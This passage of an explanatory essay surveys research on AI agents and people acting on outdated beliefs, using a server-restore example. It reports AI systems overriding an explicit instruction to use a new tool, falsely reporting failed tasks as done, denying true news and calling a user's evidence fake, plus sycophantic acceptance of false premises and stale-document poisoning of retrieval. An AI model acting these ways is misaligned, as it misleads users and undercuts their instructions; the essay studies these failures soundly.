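Even if 0.89 is correct, it is only the probability that the engineer hasn't seen the entry. A colleague could have restored B without telling the engineer or the agent. If the agent thinks there is a 75% chance that nobody has restored B, given that the engineer hasn't seen the entry, the probability that the engineer is both unaware and wrong is 0.89 × 0.75, or about 0.67. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

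### Modelling what the other person believes

To apply Bayes' rule, an agent needs a list of explanations to compare. It could produce one by adapting a method from automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) represents the planner's and the person's views of a task as two models. Each model lists the starting facts, the goal and the possible actions, including what each action requires, what it changes and how much it uses of resources such as time. A plan can be the best way to reach the goal in the planner's model but look wasteful or impossible in the person's. Model reconciliation means finding changes to the person's model that make the plan the best one there too.

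Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. To take a block across a room, Fetch plans to pick it up, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the danger sees no point in tucking. The smallest correction that explains the plan is that Fetch must tuck in its arm before moving. The correction doesn't need to mention crouching, because the plan has no separate crouching step.

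But the shortest explanation can fail later. If the person learns that Fetch must also crouch to move, they may think the plan is missing a step, because they don't know that tucking the arm also makes Fetch crouch. A slightly longer explanation would include both facts, so the plan would still make sense to them whatever else they learned about the robot.

Explanations of both kinds can be short. In block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten ways, the smallest sufficient explanations contained two or three corrections, and the more durable ones contained three to five. But finding them took a lot of computing. On one problem, finding the smallest explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and nearly two hours when they differed in ten.

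In the server story, the agent may want to leave the traffic on server A while it checks B. An engineer who thinks B is healthy would see this as a pointless delay. The agent can justify the delay with one correction, that a technician replaced B's disk at 11:30, and leave out the rest of the log. Logically, "B has no data" would justify it just as well. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that there can be several smallest explanations and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

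An agent could also run the method in reverse, looking for small changes to its own model that would make the engineer's instruction the best plan. It might find that the instruction makes sense if nobody replaced the disk, if somebody has since restored it, or if A is about to fail. The agent would still need other evidence to choose between these explanations.

The original method assumes that the planner already has the person's model, which is what the server agent is trying to work out. It also changes only the person's model, moving it towards the planner's. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could instead argue for changing the robot's model, but their algorithms don't search for such changes. So the method won't reveal when the agent's own information is out of date.

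Spillner and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to estimate what its user knows. The robot keeps a memory of its dealings with the user and rates the evidence that the user knows each fact. A fact gets three stars if the user told the robot about it, two if the robot knows that the user has perceived it, and one if the user has agreed with it in the past. When the robot's behaviour surprises the user, it explains the fact with the fewest stars, because the user is least likely to know it. In their example of the robot and the birthday cake, the only relevant fact without any stars is the temperature on the patio.

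By this method, the disk replacement would have no stars unless the engineer had opened the log or talked about the replacement, so the agent would mention it first. That seems right, but the stars measure whether the user shares a belief, and a shared belief can be outdated. For example, "B is healthy" would get three stars because the engineer said it. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that several facts may have no support, that old support may mislead if the user changes their mind, and that either side may have outdated knowledge. They propose the model but don't test it on users.

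Language models can estimate a person's beliefs without a hand-built model, but they tend to do better when told to. *BASIS* contains 390 scenarios in which a user's request rests on a mistaken belief. In software scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24 out of 100 for its solutions when asked simply to help, and 39 when asked to first work out the user's beliefs and background and then use them in its answer. The score rose to 58 with five earlier turns of interaction to read, and to 68 with ten.

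Ruan and colleagues also gave models the beliefs and backgrounds of users from unrelated scenarios, which made the models' solutions worse on average. So a wrong guess about what the engineer knows may be worse than no guess. Longer histories may also help less in practice, because a language model wrote these histories to provide evidence about the user's belief. Real conversations can go on for a long time without revealing what the user believes.

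### When neither side notices the mismatch

The agent in the server story notices a contradiction. Suppose instead that it assumes the engineer knows about the new disk and has already arranged a restoration. It replies "On it", and the engineer, who is thinking of B as it was at 09:00, takes this as agreement. Each now has a different belief about B and thinks the other shares it.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) calls this silent divergence. It studies the Map Task, a collection of recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route using maps that differ slightly. Say the guide's map shows two wheat fields and the follower's shows only one. When the guide mentions a wheat field, the follower may assume it is the one on their own map when the guide means the other, and both carry on confidently.

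To detect this, the method records four things each time a speaker mentions a landmark:

1. which landmark the speaker meant
2. which one the listener understood
3. which one the speaker thinks the listener understood
4. which one the listener thinks the speaker meant

In silent divergence, the listener misunderstands the speaker, but both think the listener understood correctly. If the speaker's belief about the listener is accurate, the speaker has noticed the mismatch and can start to repair it, and the same goes for the listener. Zhu and colleagues combine these comparisons with signs of hesitation and differences between the maps into a score they call friction, which is higher when a misunderstanding is more likely.

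GPT-5 read the dialogue and the maps to infer the beliefs about the other person's beliefs. On 60 examples, its answers matched those of one human annotator, an author of the paper, about 80% of the time. The full method found 45 of the 69 misunderstandings in the test conversations, or 65%. Without the beliefs about beliefs, that fell to 26%. The 26% is exactly what remains after subtracting the cases credited to those beliefs, so a detector redesigned to work without them might do better.

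An earlier version asked for a judgement from the immediate context of each mention and did worse than a rule that always answered "true". The surrounding conversation often didn't show that the two people had different landmarks in mind. The mismatch became clear only when someone later corrected or contradicted the other, or when the task went wrong. The final version therefore lets GPT-5 use later parts of the conversation to reconstruct what people believed earlier. The 65% score was achieved with hindsight that an agent deciding at 14:00 wouldn't have.

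Zhu and colleagues then used the friction scores to train a model to decide when to step in during a conversation. The model saw only the dialogue and a short summary of what its own side believed. Two versions trained this way scored about 0.42 on a measure of how well they stepped in when needed and stayed quiet otherwise, where 1 is perfect. A model trained with a standard method scored 0.34. But the untrained model, given the same summary, already scored 0.41, so most of the benefit came from the summary rather than the training.

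A live agent can compensate for its lack of hindsight by comparing the conversation with outside evidence, such as the log, and by asking questions. Asking whether anyone has restored B since 11:30 immediately brings out the kind of evidence that Zhu and colleagues had to find later in the transcripts.

### The STALE benchmark

*STALE*, by Chao, Bai and colleagues (May 2026), is the largest test described here of whether models notice outdated facts about a person. Each of its 400 scenarios pairs an old statement with a newer one that makes it out of date without openly contradicting it. For example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, says they have just broken a leg. Language models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers checked and edited them. Each pair of statements appears in a history of 50 conversations totalling about 150,000 tokens, mostly on unrelated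 subjects.

Half the scenarios involve a direct change, in which both statements concern the same fact. For example, a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The other half involve a knock-on change, in which news about one thing makes a belief about something else outdated, as with the broken leg.

Each scenario has three tests. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, such as "does the user still commute by cycling?" The second is a request that assumes the old fact, such as "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" The third is a request that depends on the new fact but mentions neither statement, such as one for a commute plan for the week. The second test is closest to the server story because the researchers wrote its questions to sound as if the person asking had missed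 the update.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, for direct changes before the slash and for knock-on changes after it. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems, which store notes from past conversations and retrieve them for a model.

| Model or system | Direct question | Outdated premise | Task needing the new fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
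| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 / 25 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36 / 21.5 | 1 / 0 | 21.5 / 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5 / 9 | 1.5 / 0 | 21.5 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 5 | 8 / 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2.6 |
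| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

When asked, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always identified a directly changed fact as out of date, but it accepted the same fact in 70% of requests that assumed it was still true. Most other models almost never resisted an outdated premise. Four more memory systems, all running on GPT-4o mini, scored between 5% and 8% overall, slightly below GPT-4o mini alone.

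A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked the answers. Its marks matched human marks on 96% of a sample of 240 answers, so marking errors don't explain the low scores, although most of the errors it made were too strict.

### Why models accept an outdated premise

Part of the explanation is that a question can steer a model towards old information. Chao and colleagues found that when a request to LightMem contained an outdated premise, the system retrieved the newer evidence 77.5% of the time but ranked the old evidence first in 84.5% of cases. Even when the newer evidence was present, 99% of the answers were wrong. In one scenario, the user had moved from Seattle to Austin. The system reported the move when asked about it directly, but when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it ranked the old Seattle note first and the best Austin note tenth, and gave advice about Seattle.

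The system also rarely determined which note was current. When new evidence arrived, LightMem found the related old note among its top three matches 60.5% of the time, but marked only 3.3% of those notes for updating. Both versions stayed in memory, and the wording of the next question affected which one influenced the answer.

The form of the request may matter too. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that routine task requests suppress corrections that models are able to make. In one of its test prompts, the user requests a summary of the educational philosophy of Stanford's president, Elon Musk. A model can write that summary without addressing whether Musk runs Stanford. Someone who says "Move the traffic to B" is likewise requesting an action rather than a judgement about B.

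Another possible cause is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a claim because a person made it rather than because the evidence supports it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) suggests that sycophancy isn't the full explanation. Models also followed false claims from sources other than the user, and telling them that the user would see the answer made little difference. When the user and another source disagreed, models that changed their answers tended to side with the source the prompt presented as more trustworthy. This suggests that models treat a premise partly as evidence. An agent might therefore resist an outdated premise better if its context showed the source and time of each claim, although the experiment varied trustworthiness rather than dates.

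### Settling what is current before the question arrives

Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to decide which facts are current as soon as new information comes in. When a user mentions a broken leg, the system looks for older notes that the injury could affect, including notes on other subjects such as travel. A language model then decides whether to keep each note, mark it as outdated, replace it, or record that the current state is unknown. If a later question assumes that an outdated note is still true, the system rejects the premise and answers from the current notes.

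CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, and its score on outdated premises from zero to more than 75%. It helped less with tasks that needed the new fact, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did better without any memory system. CUPMem also relies on a fixed list of areas in which people's circumstances change, and it cost about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

Later work has raised some of these scores. *TRACE* (2026), another method for managing memory, reached about 90% with a Gemini model on two of its three groups of knock-on scenarios. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) raised accuracy on STALE from 69% to 74% by repairing draft answers. But a model that notices a problem may still not act on it. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and four other models on conflicting memories. The models often described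 the conflict but didn't ask the question that would have resolved it or choose a reversible action.

STALE also doesn't test whether a model allows for the possibility that its own observations are wrong or outdated, which is the hardest part of the server story. Each history contains one relevant change, and the model should always follow the newer statement, so it could do well by trusting the latest thing it had read. The server agent would be wrong to do that if a colleague had restored B at 13:30.

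Checking every premise could produce more false alarms than correct ones, because most premises are true. Suppose 5 in every 100 instructions rest on an outdated fact, and a checker catches 80% of those but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. It would raise about 4 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so roughly 70% of its alarms would be wrong. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak checking of presuppositions made models worse at answering questions in general. The server agent can avoid many false alarms by questioning only the premises that its own timestamped evidence contradicts, such as B's health after 11:30.

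## How often is the AI's training knowledge the outdated side?

The server agent can tell how old its information is by comparing its 11:30 log entry with the clock. Knowledge from training usually has no timestamp, so an agent that relies on it can contradict a correct overseer without any sign that its own information is old. Researchers have measured parts of this problem and users have reported striking examples, but neither the research nor the reports show how often it happens in ordinary use.

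### Why a model's sense of the present lags

Part of the delay comes from people using a model long after its knowledge cutoff. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), Wired asked ChatGPT about that day's news in January 2026, using a version with a cutoff of September 2024. Without a search, that model's knowledge was more than fifteen months out of date.

Training data also contains more text about older facts. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the last months before a cutoff tend to have less coverage. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted how often each year appeared in phrases like "In 2015" in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in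 the second, although the data ran to 2023.

Unless someone puts the date in its context, a model also has to infer the date from its training. Its answer will be close to when the training data ended, which makes it a poor estimate of today's date. For models with post-training, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the inferred year fell within a year of the end of the post-training data.

A model's outdated knowledge can do harm even when no one mentions a date. *LLMLagBench* warns that a model might rely on recently outdated medical knowledge when it gives health advice. Models also get worse at judging claims that postdate their training. *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of fact-checking, compared claims from before 2024 with more recent ones and reported that models performed much worse on the recent ones.

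### Stated cutoffs and real ones

A model's stated cutoff is an unreliable guide to what it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one version of each question, the model only had to choose the right value. In another, it also had to say whether it knew the answer or was guessing. The researchers scored accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, with controls so that simple strategies such as repeating last month's figure earned no credit. Guessing would score about 27%.

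Llama 3.3 70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing on facts from after mid-2021. It still often claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. GPT-5 instead understated its knowledge. It claimed to know only 38% of the facts but got 76% right, including 61% of those it said it didn't know.

Monthly statistics are fairly obscure, and a model may well know about a famous event more recent than the last inflation figure it reliably knows. Still, the results mean that an agent can't settle a disagreement with its overseer by checking whether the subject falls before its stated cutoff, or by relying on its own sense of what it knows.

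### Two different current years

Telling a model the date may change only part of its behaviour. Van Adrichem and colleagues used two methods to measure the year a model treats as current. First, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and checked which verb it was likely to produce next. "Was" and "were" counted as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The first year for which present and future verbs were more likely than past ones was taken as the year implied by the model's use of tense. Second, they asked the model for the current year directly, in ten different wordings.

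The tense test was run on 13 base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. The year it implied differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average. The models had picked up this date without being taught it, by learning which years people write about in the past tense.

The year a model states, by contrast, comes mainly from post-training. Before post-training, the smaller of two OLMo 2 models gave answers that averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the prompt. After the first stage of post-training, it consistently gave 2023. When the researchers retrained it on examples with every year shifted by a fixed amount, such as 200 years, the stated year shifted by the same amount. The year implied by verb tense matched the new date in only one of eight models trained this way.

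A date in the prompt had a similarly uneven effect. The researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 with the year in its prompt, then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250 given as the current year. It stated the given year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its use of tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time.

The second figure probably exaggerates the problem for everyday use, because it includes years such as 1988 and 2223, which nobody needs a model to accept as the present. The year implied by the model's tense always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all of the roughly six successes must have come from the twelve target years in that range. For example, when the prompt gave the year as 2029, the model's tense shifted to 2029. Giving the model a date a year or two after its training may therefore work about half the time, although some of those twelve years were already close to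 the model's starting point.

Results for other models varied. Three versions of Qwen3.5, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, always stated the year given in the prompt. The largest also used verb tenses that fit that year for 53% of the target years, while the other two did so for about 1%. Directly editing a model's internal values could change either the year it stated or the year its verb tenses implied, but changing one barely affected the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that language models have no single, consistent notion of the current year.

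Qian and colleagues found a comparable split between the knowledge GPT-5 reported and the knowledge it used. When they told it to answer as though the date were earlier, the share of questions on which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

Developers still have good reason to put the date in the context, because without it a model will probably get the year wrong. But a model that correctly gives the year as 2026 may still treat 2025 as the future in other ways. Van Adrichem and colleagues didn't test whether this makes a model more likely to dispute what a user says.

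### Knowing the newer fact and giving the older one

A model's training data may include both an outdated fact and its replacement. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They used Wikidata, a public database, to collect 8,746 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which one person replaced another as a head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach. They asked four base models who held each post and compared the probabilities each model gave the old and new names. They then repeated the question with a date from the newer person's term added.

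The researchers set aside cases in which a model gave the new name a very low probability even with the date, because the model may never have learned about the change. They counted a remaining case as a conflict if the model preferred the old name without the date and the new name with it. For the conflicts, they also tried adding a date in front of the original question and, separately, adding a short request for the current, most up-to-date fact.

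| Model | Conflicts, as a share of changes the model could recall | Conflicts resolved by a date | Conflicts resolved by asking for the latest fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4% | 61% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 78% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 79% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 81% | 19% |

The 61% to 81% success rate for prompts that included a date is less impressive than it looks, because a case counted as a conflict only if a slightly different wording of the date had already produced the newer name. This selection also favours the date over the request for the latest fact. That request failed in most conflicts even though the model could produce the latest fact, which may be the more useful result. Someone who asks "Who is the current chief executive?" may still get an outdated name, despite having made clear that they want the newest one.

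Conflicts also explain only a minority of the models' outdated preferences. Each model preferred the old name for 53% or 54% of all 8,746 changes. In most of those cases, the model either hadn't learned the new name well enough or still preferred the old one when the question included a date. Adding a date can't bring out a fact the model never learned, so an agent would need a search or another outside source.

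To find out where the preference for the old name arises, Hossain and colleagues copied a small part of a model's internal activity from the dated question into its processing of the undated one. At the most effective layer, this switched the preferred answer in 72% to 85% of conflicts, which supports the idea that the model had the newer fact but favoured the older one. Predicting which questions need a date remains unsolved. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector to predict which questions would cause a conflict, but it scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. Elbadry and colleagues' classifier scored far higher, but its task was to distinguish outdated answers from apparently invented ones.

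All four models are small, and none had the post-training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Hossain and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to two names instead of grading written answers. When the models wrote freely, they often didn't name anyone.

### When the AI corrected someone who was right

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3 and told it that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model, whose pretraining data ended in 2024, rejected the date and accused him of trickery. Karpathy showed it articles and images from 2025, but it called them fakes. He then realised that he had left its search tool off. Once he turned the tool on, the model accepted the date and apologised.

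Karpathy suspected that he had an early version with an outdated system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so the released model may have behaved differently. The 2025 article he showed it was good evidence that 2025 had arrived, but the model took it as certain that 2025 had not arrived and concluded that the article must be fake.

The same kind of mistake can come up in routine work. The code editor Cursor has an automated reviewer, BugBot, that checks proposed code changes for errors. In 2025, a programmer proposed replacing an older Claude model with Claude Sonnet 4 in a program. BugBot reported this as a bug, stating that "Claude 4" didn't exist, that the new name broke Anthropic's naming conventions, and that the program's requests to the model would fail. The programmer guessed in a Cursor forum post, *FALSE BUG*, that BugBot was running on an older model and that its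 prompt didn't include the date.

BugBot rejected the name claude-sonnet-4-20250514, which contains a date. The older name, claude-3-5-sonnet-latest, had the version number before "sonnet" instead of after it. BugBot seems to have treated the older pattern as a fixed rule, so its information about both the naming convention and which models existed was outdated. But it only flagged the supposed bug and left the decision to the programmer, who said that Cursor still worked.

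An agent that Microsoft tested in 2026 acted on its outdated belief instead. The company was preparing a new command-line tool for starting projects that extend SharePoint, its software for company websites, to replace one based on a program called Yeoman. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) reports that when testers asked the agent to set up a project, it ignored the new tool and wrote the old Yeoman command from memory. When they explicitly told it to use the new tool, it concluded that they were being imprecise and used Yeoman anyway.

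The agent overrode the instruction, though it seems to have treated this as a sensible reading of it. Microsoft attributes the problem to an imbalance in the training data, where an established tool may have ten years of tutorials and its replacement six months of announcements. A descriptive-sounding name, such as "the new CLI" (command-line interface), makes the misreading easier because it could also refer to the old tool. In one evaluation, the model's reasoning included the possibility that a new tool had come out, but the model found too little support for this in its training knowledge and went back to the established tool.

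The instruction was evidence that the tool existed, since developers seldom ask for one that doesn't. Looking up the current documentation would have been an easy way to check. The server agent could make the same mistake if the engineer told it to move the traffic with a command that came out after its training cutoff. It might "correct" the command to an older one that no longer works, or that does something different.

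Microsoft recommends putting the exact new command in the agent's context and telling it not to use the old one. The company reports that models follow an explicit "do not use" more reliably than a simple recommendation to use the new command. It doesn't name the agent or give the number of trials, so its account shows that an agent's training knowledge can be outdated, but not how often this happens.

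The best-known case dates from 3 January 2026, when US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in an attack on Caracas. When Wired asked ChatGPT about it hours later, the answer began "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, responded that no credible reporting supported the premise and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make this mistake.

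A journalist at the Indian news site Republic World ran a separate test, reported in *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (5 January 2026). Gemini, Grok and Perplexity used current information from the web, confirmed the capture and cited several sources. ChatGPT presented the reports as speculation. When later asked whether the operation was legal, it said that Donald Trump was not the sitting US president.

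### Was the cutoff to blame for the Maduro answers?

Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, argued that the models on their own are "inevitably stuck in the past" because their knowledge depends on when they were trained. Wired likewise called the answers expected behaviour. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR, arguing that ChatGPT would have given outdated answers consistently if the training cutoff were the real limit. When the Tow Center tried Wired's question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

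The Tow Center concluded that the fault lay in how chatbots decide when to search. Searching costs money and slows down the answer, so chatbots use automated systems to choose which questions need it. These systems can wrongly treat a question about today's news as one the model can answer from training. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that its system had marked the question as "likely fraud", so it used less computing power on the answer and may have used old data. The Tow Center considers this a product defect because companies advertise live search and users can't see when it hasn't run.

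The objection is persuasive but not conclusively supported. Only hours after Wired's test, Marcus found that OpenAI had apparently fixed this particular problem, so the correct answer on 5 January may have come from a deliberate fix rather than inconsistent searching. Republic World's results, published the same day, suggest that any fix was incomplete.

They also suggest that searching isn't always enough. According to Republic World, ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts about the capture and still cast doubt on it, much as Gemini 3 had dismissed Karpathy's articles. The remark about Trump is also hard to blame on the cutoff, which Republic World gives as 31 August 2025, seven months after Trump took office. If that date is right, the model may have had both the old fact and the new one, as in the conflicts that Hossain and colleagues studied. Alternatively, the chatbot may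 have passed the question to a model with an earlier cutoff.

ChatGPT's training cutoff and failure to search don't explain why it flatly denied the raid. Text collected up to September 2024 would contain no report of a raid in January 2026 whether or not it took place, so the lack of a report was no reason to doubt the user. The same applies to BugBot and Claude Sonnet 4, if BugBot's model finished training before Sonnet 4 was released. ChatGPT could have said that it had no information after September 2024 and hadn't searched. A surprising claim can still justify some suspicion, depending on who should bear the burden of proof, but the model would need grounds other than the absence of the event from its training data.

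A search helps most when the model treats the results as newer evidence rather than as another claim to test against its memory. Even then, facts can change again during a long task.

### How common is the error?

These four cases can't show how often current models wrongly correct their users. People reported them because they were striking or annoying, and people rarely post on a forum when a code reviewer accepts a new model name. The reports also leave out the times when the AI was right and the person had outdated information. Developers have since released newer models, and they can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight by adjusting when it searches.

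The controlled studies don't fill this gap. Hossain and colleagues say their rates aren't estimates of how common the problem is in real use, because they chose only facts that had changed. Most questions people ask an assistant don't depend on recent changes, such as who took over a post last year. The models in the study also had no search tool, while many current assistants have one.

A useful estimate would start from a random sample of real conversations in which a user and an AI disagree about something that changes over time. Researchers would check each claim against dated records to see who was right at the time, and note whether the AI had been given the date and had run a search. They would also need to count the conversations in which the AI accepted a newer fact without comment, because the rate of wrong corrections depends on how many chances the AI had to make one.

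## How often are the AI's observations, notes and documents the outdated side?

An agent with live tools can still be out of date, because each tool result stays unchanged in its context, as the 11:30 log entry does. Saved notes and retrieved documents can go out of date in the same way. Most experiments on this problem build an outdated fact into every task, so their failure rates measure how often agents fail after something changes, but not how often such changes happen in ordinary work.

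### Tool results that no longer match the world

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, call an observation stale if it is still in the agent's context but reading the same source again would give a different result. In their example, an agent that maintains an online shop reads a configuration file that sets the minimum order for free shipping at 100. Someone then lowers the minimum to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent says no.

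To measure the problem, the researchers took 40 questions from a public dataset and saved the documents needed to answer them as files. Before each task, they changed a fact in a file, such as a name or a date. As soon as the agent had read the altered sentence, they changed the fact back, so the original answer was correct again. The same thing happens in the server story if the colleague restored B, because the agent saw a temporary state and still relies on it after it has ended.

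The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model got right with different kinds of help, and how many tokens Claude Sonnet 5 used in total.

| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens (Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 | 590,000 |
| An alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 | 610,000 |
| A before-and-after comparison to read before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 | 1,079,000 |
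| Automatic repair of the context | 40 | 40 | 40 | 503,000 |
| No change to the file at all | 40 | 40 | 40 | 285,000 |

The alert helped mainly when it led the agent to reread the file. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 tasks where it reread the file, and in only 6 of the other 22.

Concord, the software that did the automatic repair, records which file each tool result came from. When a file changes, Concord finds the affected results. If the change is small, it rewrites them; otherwise it removes them and prompts the agent to reread the file. The perfect score comes from a narrow test, because Concord detected only edits made through one editing tool. It also doesn't correct summaries, plans or decisions that the agent has already based on the old text.

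Whether an agent looks again without such help depends on the model, the task and what the screen shows. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) had agents book clinic appointments on a website that changed a session's location after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. It succeeded in 2 when the page included a reminder to check and a link to the session's record, and in 15 when the page showed the current location. It followed the link in one of the 16 tasks that offered it.

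In a second task, agents approved insurance claims. The right amount was the claim minus the deductible, up to a policy limit that changed after the agent had read it. Opus 5 looked up the policy again every time and got all ten claims right without help. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right without help and nine when the approval page showed the current policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from none to five with the same change.

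Opus 5 may have checked the policy but not the clinic because the insurance task's instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval, while the clinic task's gave no such hint. Kadu and colleagues ran each task only once per condition and sent Gemini its screenshots in a different way, so their results aren't a ranking of the models. Opus 5's improvement on the clinic task remained statistically significant after a correction for the paper's twelve main tests, but Sonnet 5's improvement on claims did not.

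An AI may rely on outdated information even when the update is already in its context. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used prompts that gave the state of several files, followed by a notice that some had switched to the opposite state. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 0.99 on files whose listed state was still current and 0.28 on files whose listed state was outdated. Guessing would score 0.5, so the model tended to repeat the old state. Letting it reason first raised the lower score to 0.77.

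### Saved notes and old habits

Many agents carry notes or past conversations from one task to the next. The STALE benchmark tested outdated facts about a user, but an agent's knowledge of how to do a job can also go out of date. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail service, then do a similar task after the service had changed without notice.

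In one case, a calendar tool's "attendees" field was renamed "guests". An agent that had used the calendar before still filled in "attendees", even though the tool's current description listed "guests". The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no participants. With complete documentation available, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, compared with 26% to 49% for agents with outdated experience. In all but one of the 348 failures, the agent told the user the task was done.

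When the documentation left out a detail, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, current experience helped more and outdated experience hurt more. Agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with current experience and 23% with outdated experience. In a related test, agents that had practiced more before a change did worse after it, with success falling from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. A long record of success with a tool is therefore weak evidence that the tool still works the same way.

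Old notes can also outweigh what an agent currently sees. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had models cross an eight-by-eight grid of safe ice and deadly holes, with a saved note about every square. They switched some squares between ice and hole, which made about 14% of the notes wrong, and showed the model the whole current grid. GPT-4o fell into a hole in 74.4% of runs with the notes and 28.0% without them. When it first compared the notes with the grid and removed those that conflicted, it fell in 31.6% of runs.

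GPT-4o is an old model, and the effect was smaller for the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 30.0% without notes to 49.6% with them. The test also favours having no memory, because the current grid contained everything the model needed, whereas an agent usually keeps notes about things it can't see all at once.

GLM-5.1 was much worse at checking its notes when Sun and Zhang presented the grid as a picture instead of text. On a measure that combines missed changes and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it averaged above 0.88 with text and 0.067 with images, but Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.887 with the same images. An agent that reads a dashboard from a screenshot may therefore be poor at judging whether its notes are still accurate.

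Agents that can check only some of their notes may check the wrong ones. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six notes about a business and let them look up the records behind two. According to one note, a discount had hurt customer retention and the company shouldn't use it again, but a newer record had withdrawn this ban. In the main run, six models checked that note about 20% of the time, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated ban. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on that note, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

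The models checked the same note 67% of the time when it contained no ban, so a firm ban seems to have made the note look settled. In a follow-up test, a one-sentence instruction to prioritize notes that limit one of the options largely fixed the problem. For the server agent, that would mean checking "B's disk is empty", because that belief keeps it from following the engineer's instruction.

An agent can have the right value stored and still not use it. In the harder tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents acted on the latest value in only 30 of the 55 cases where their memory system had supplied it.

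### Documents that used to be right

Developers often connect a model to a document search to make up for its outdated training, but the documents can be outdated too. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals of established guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine under which courts deferred to federal agencies.

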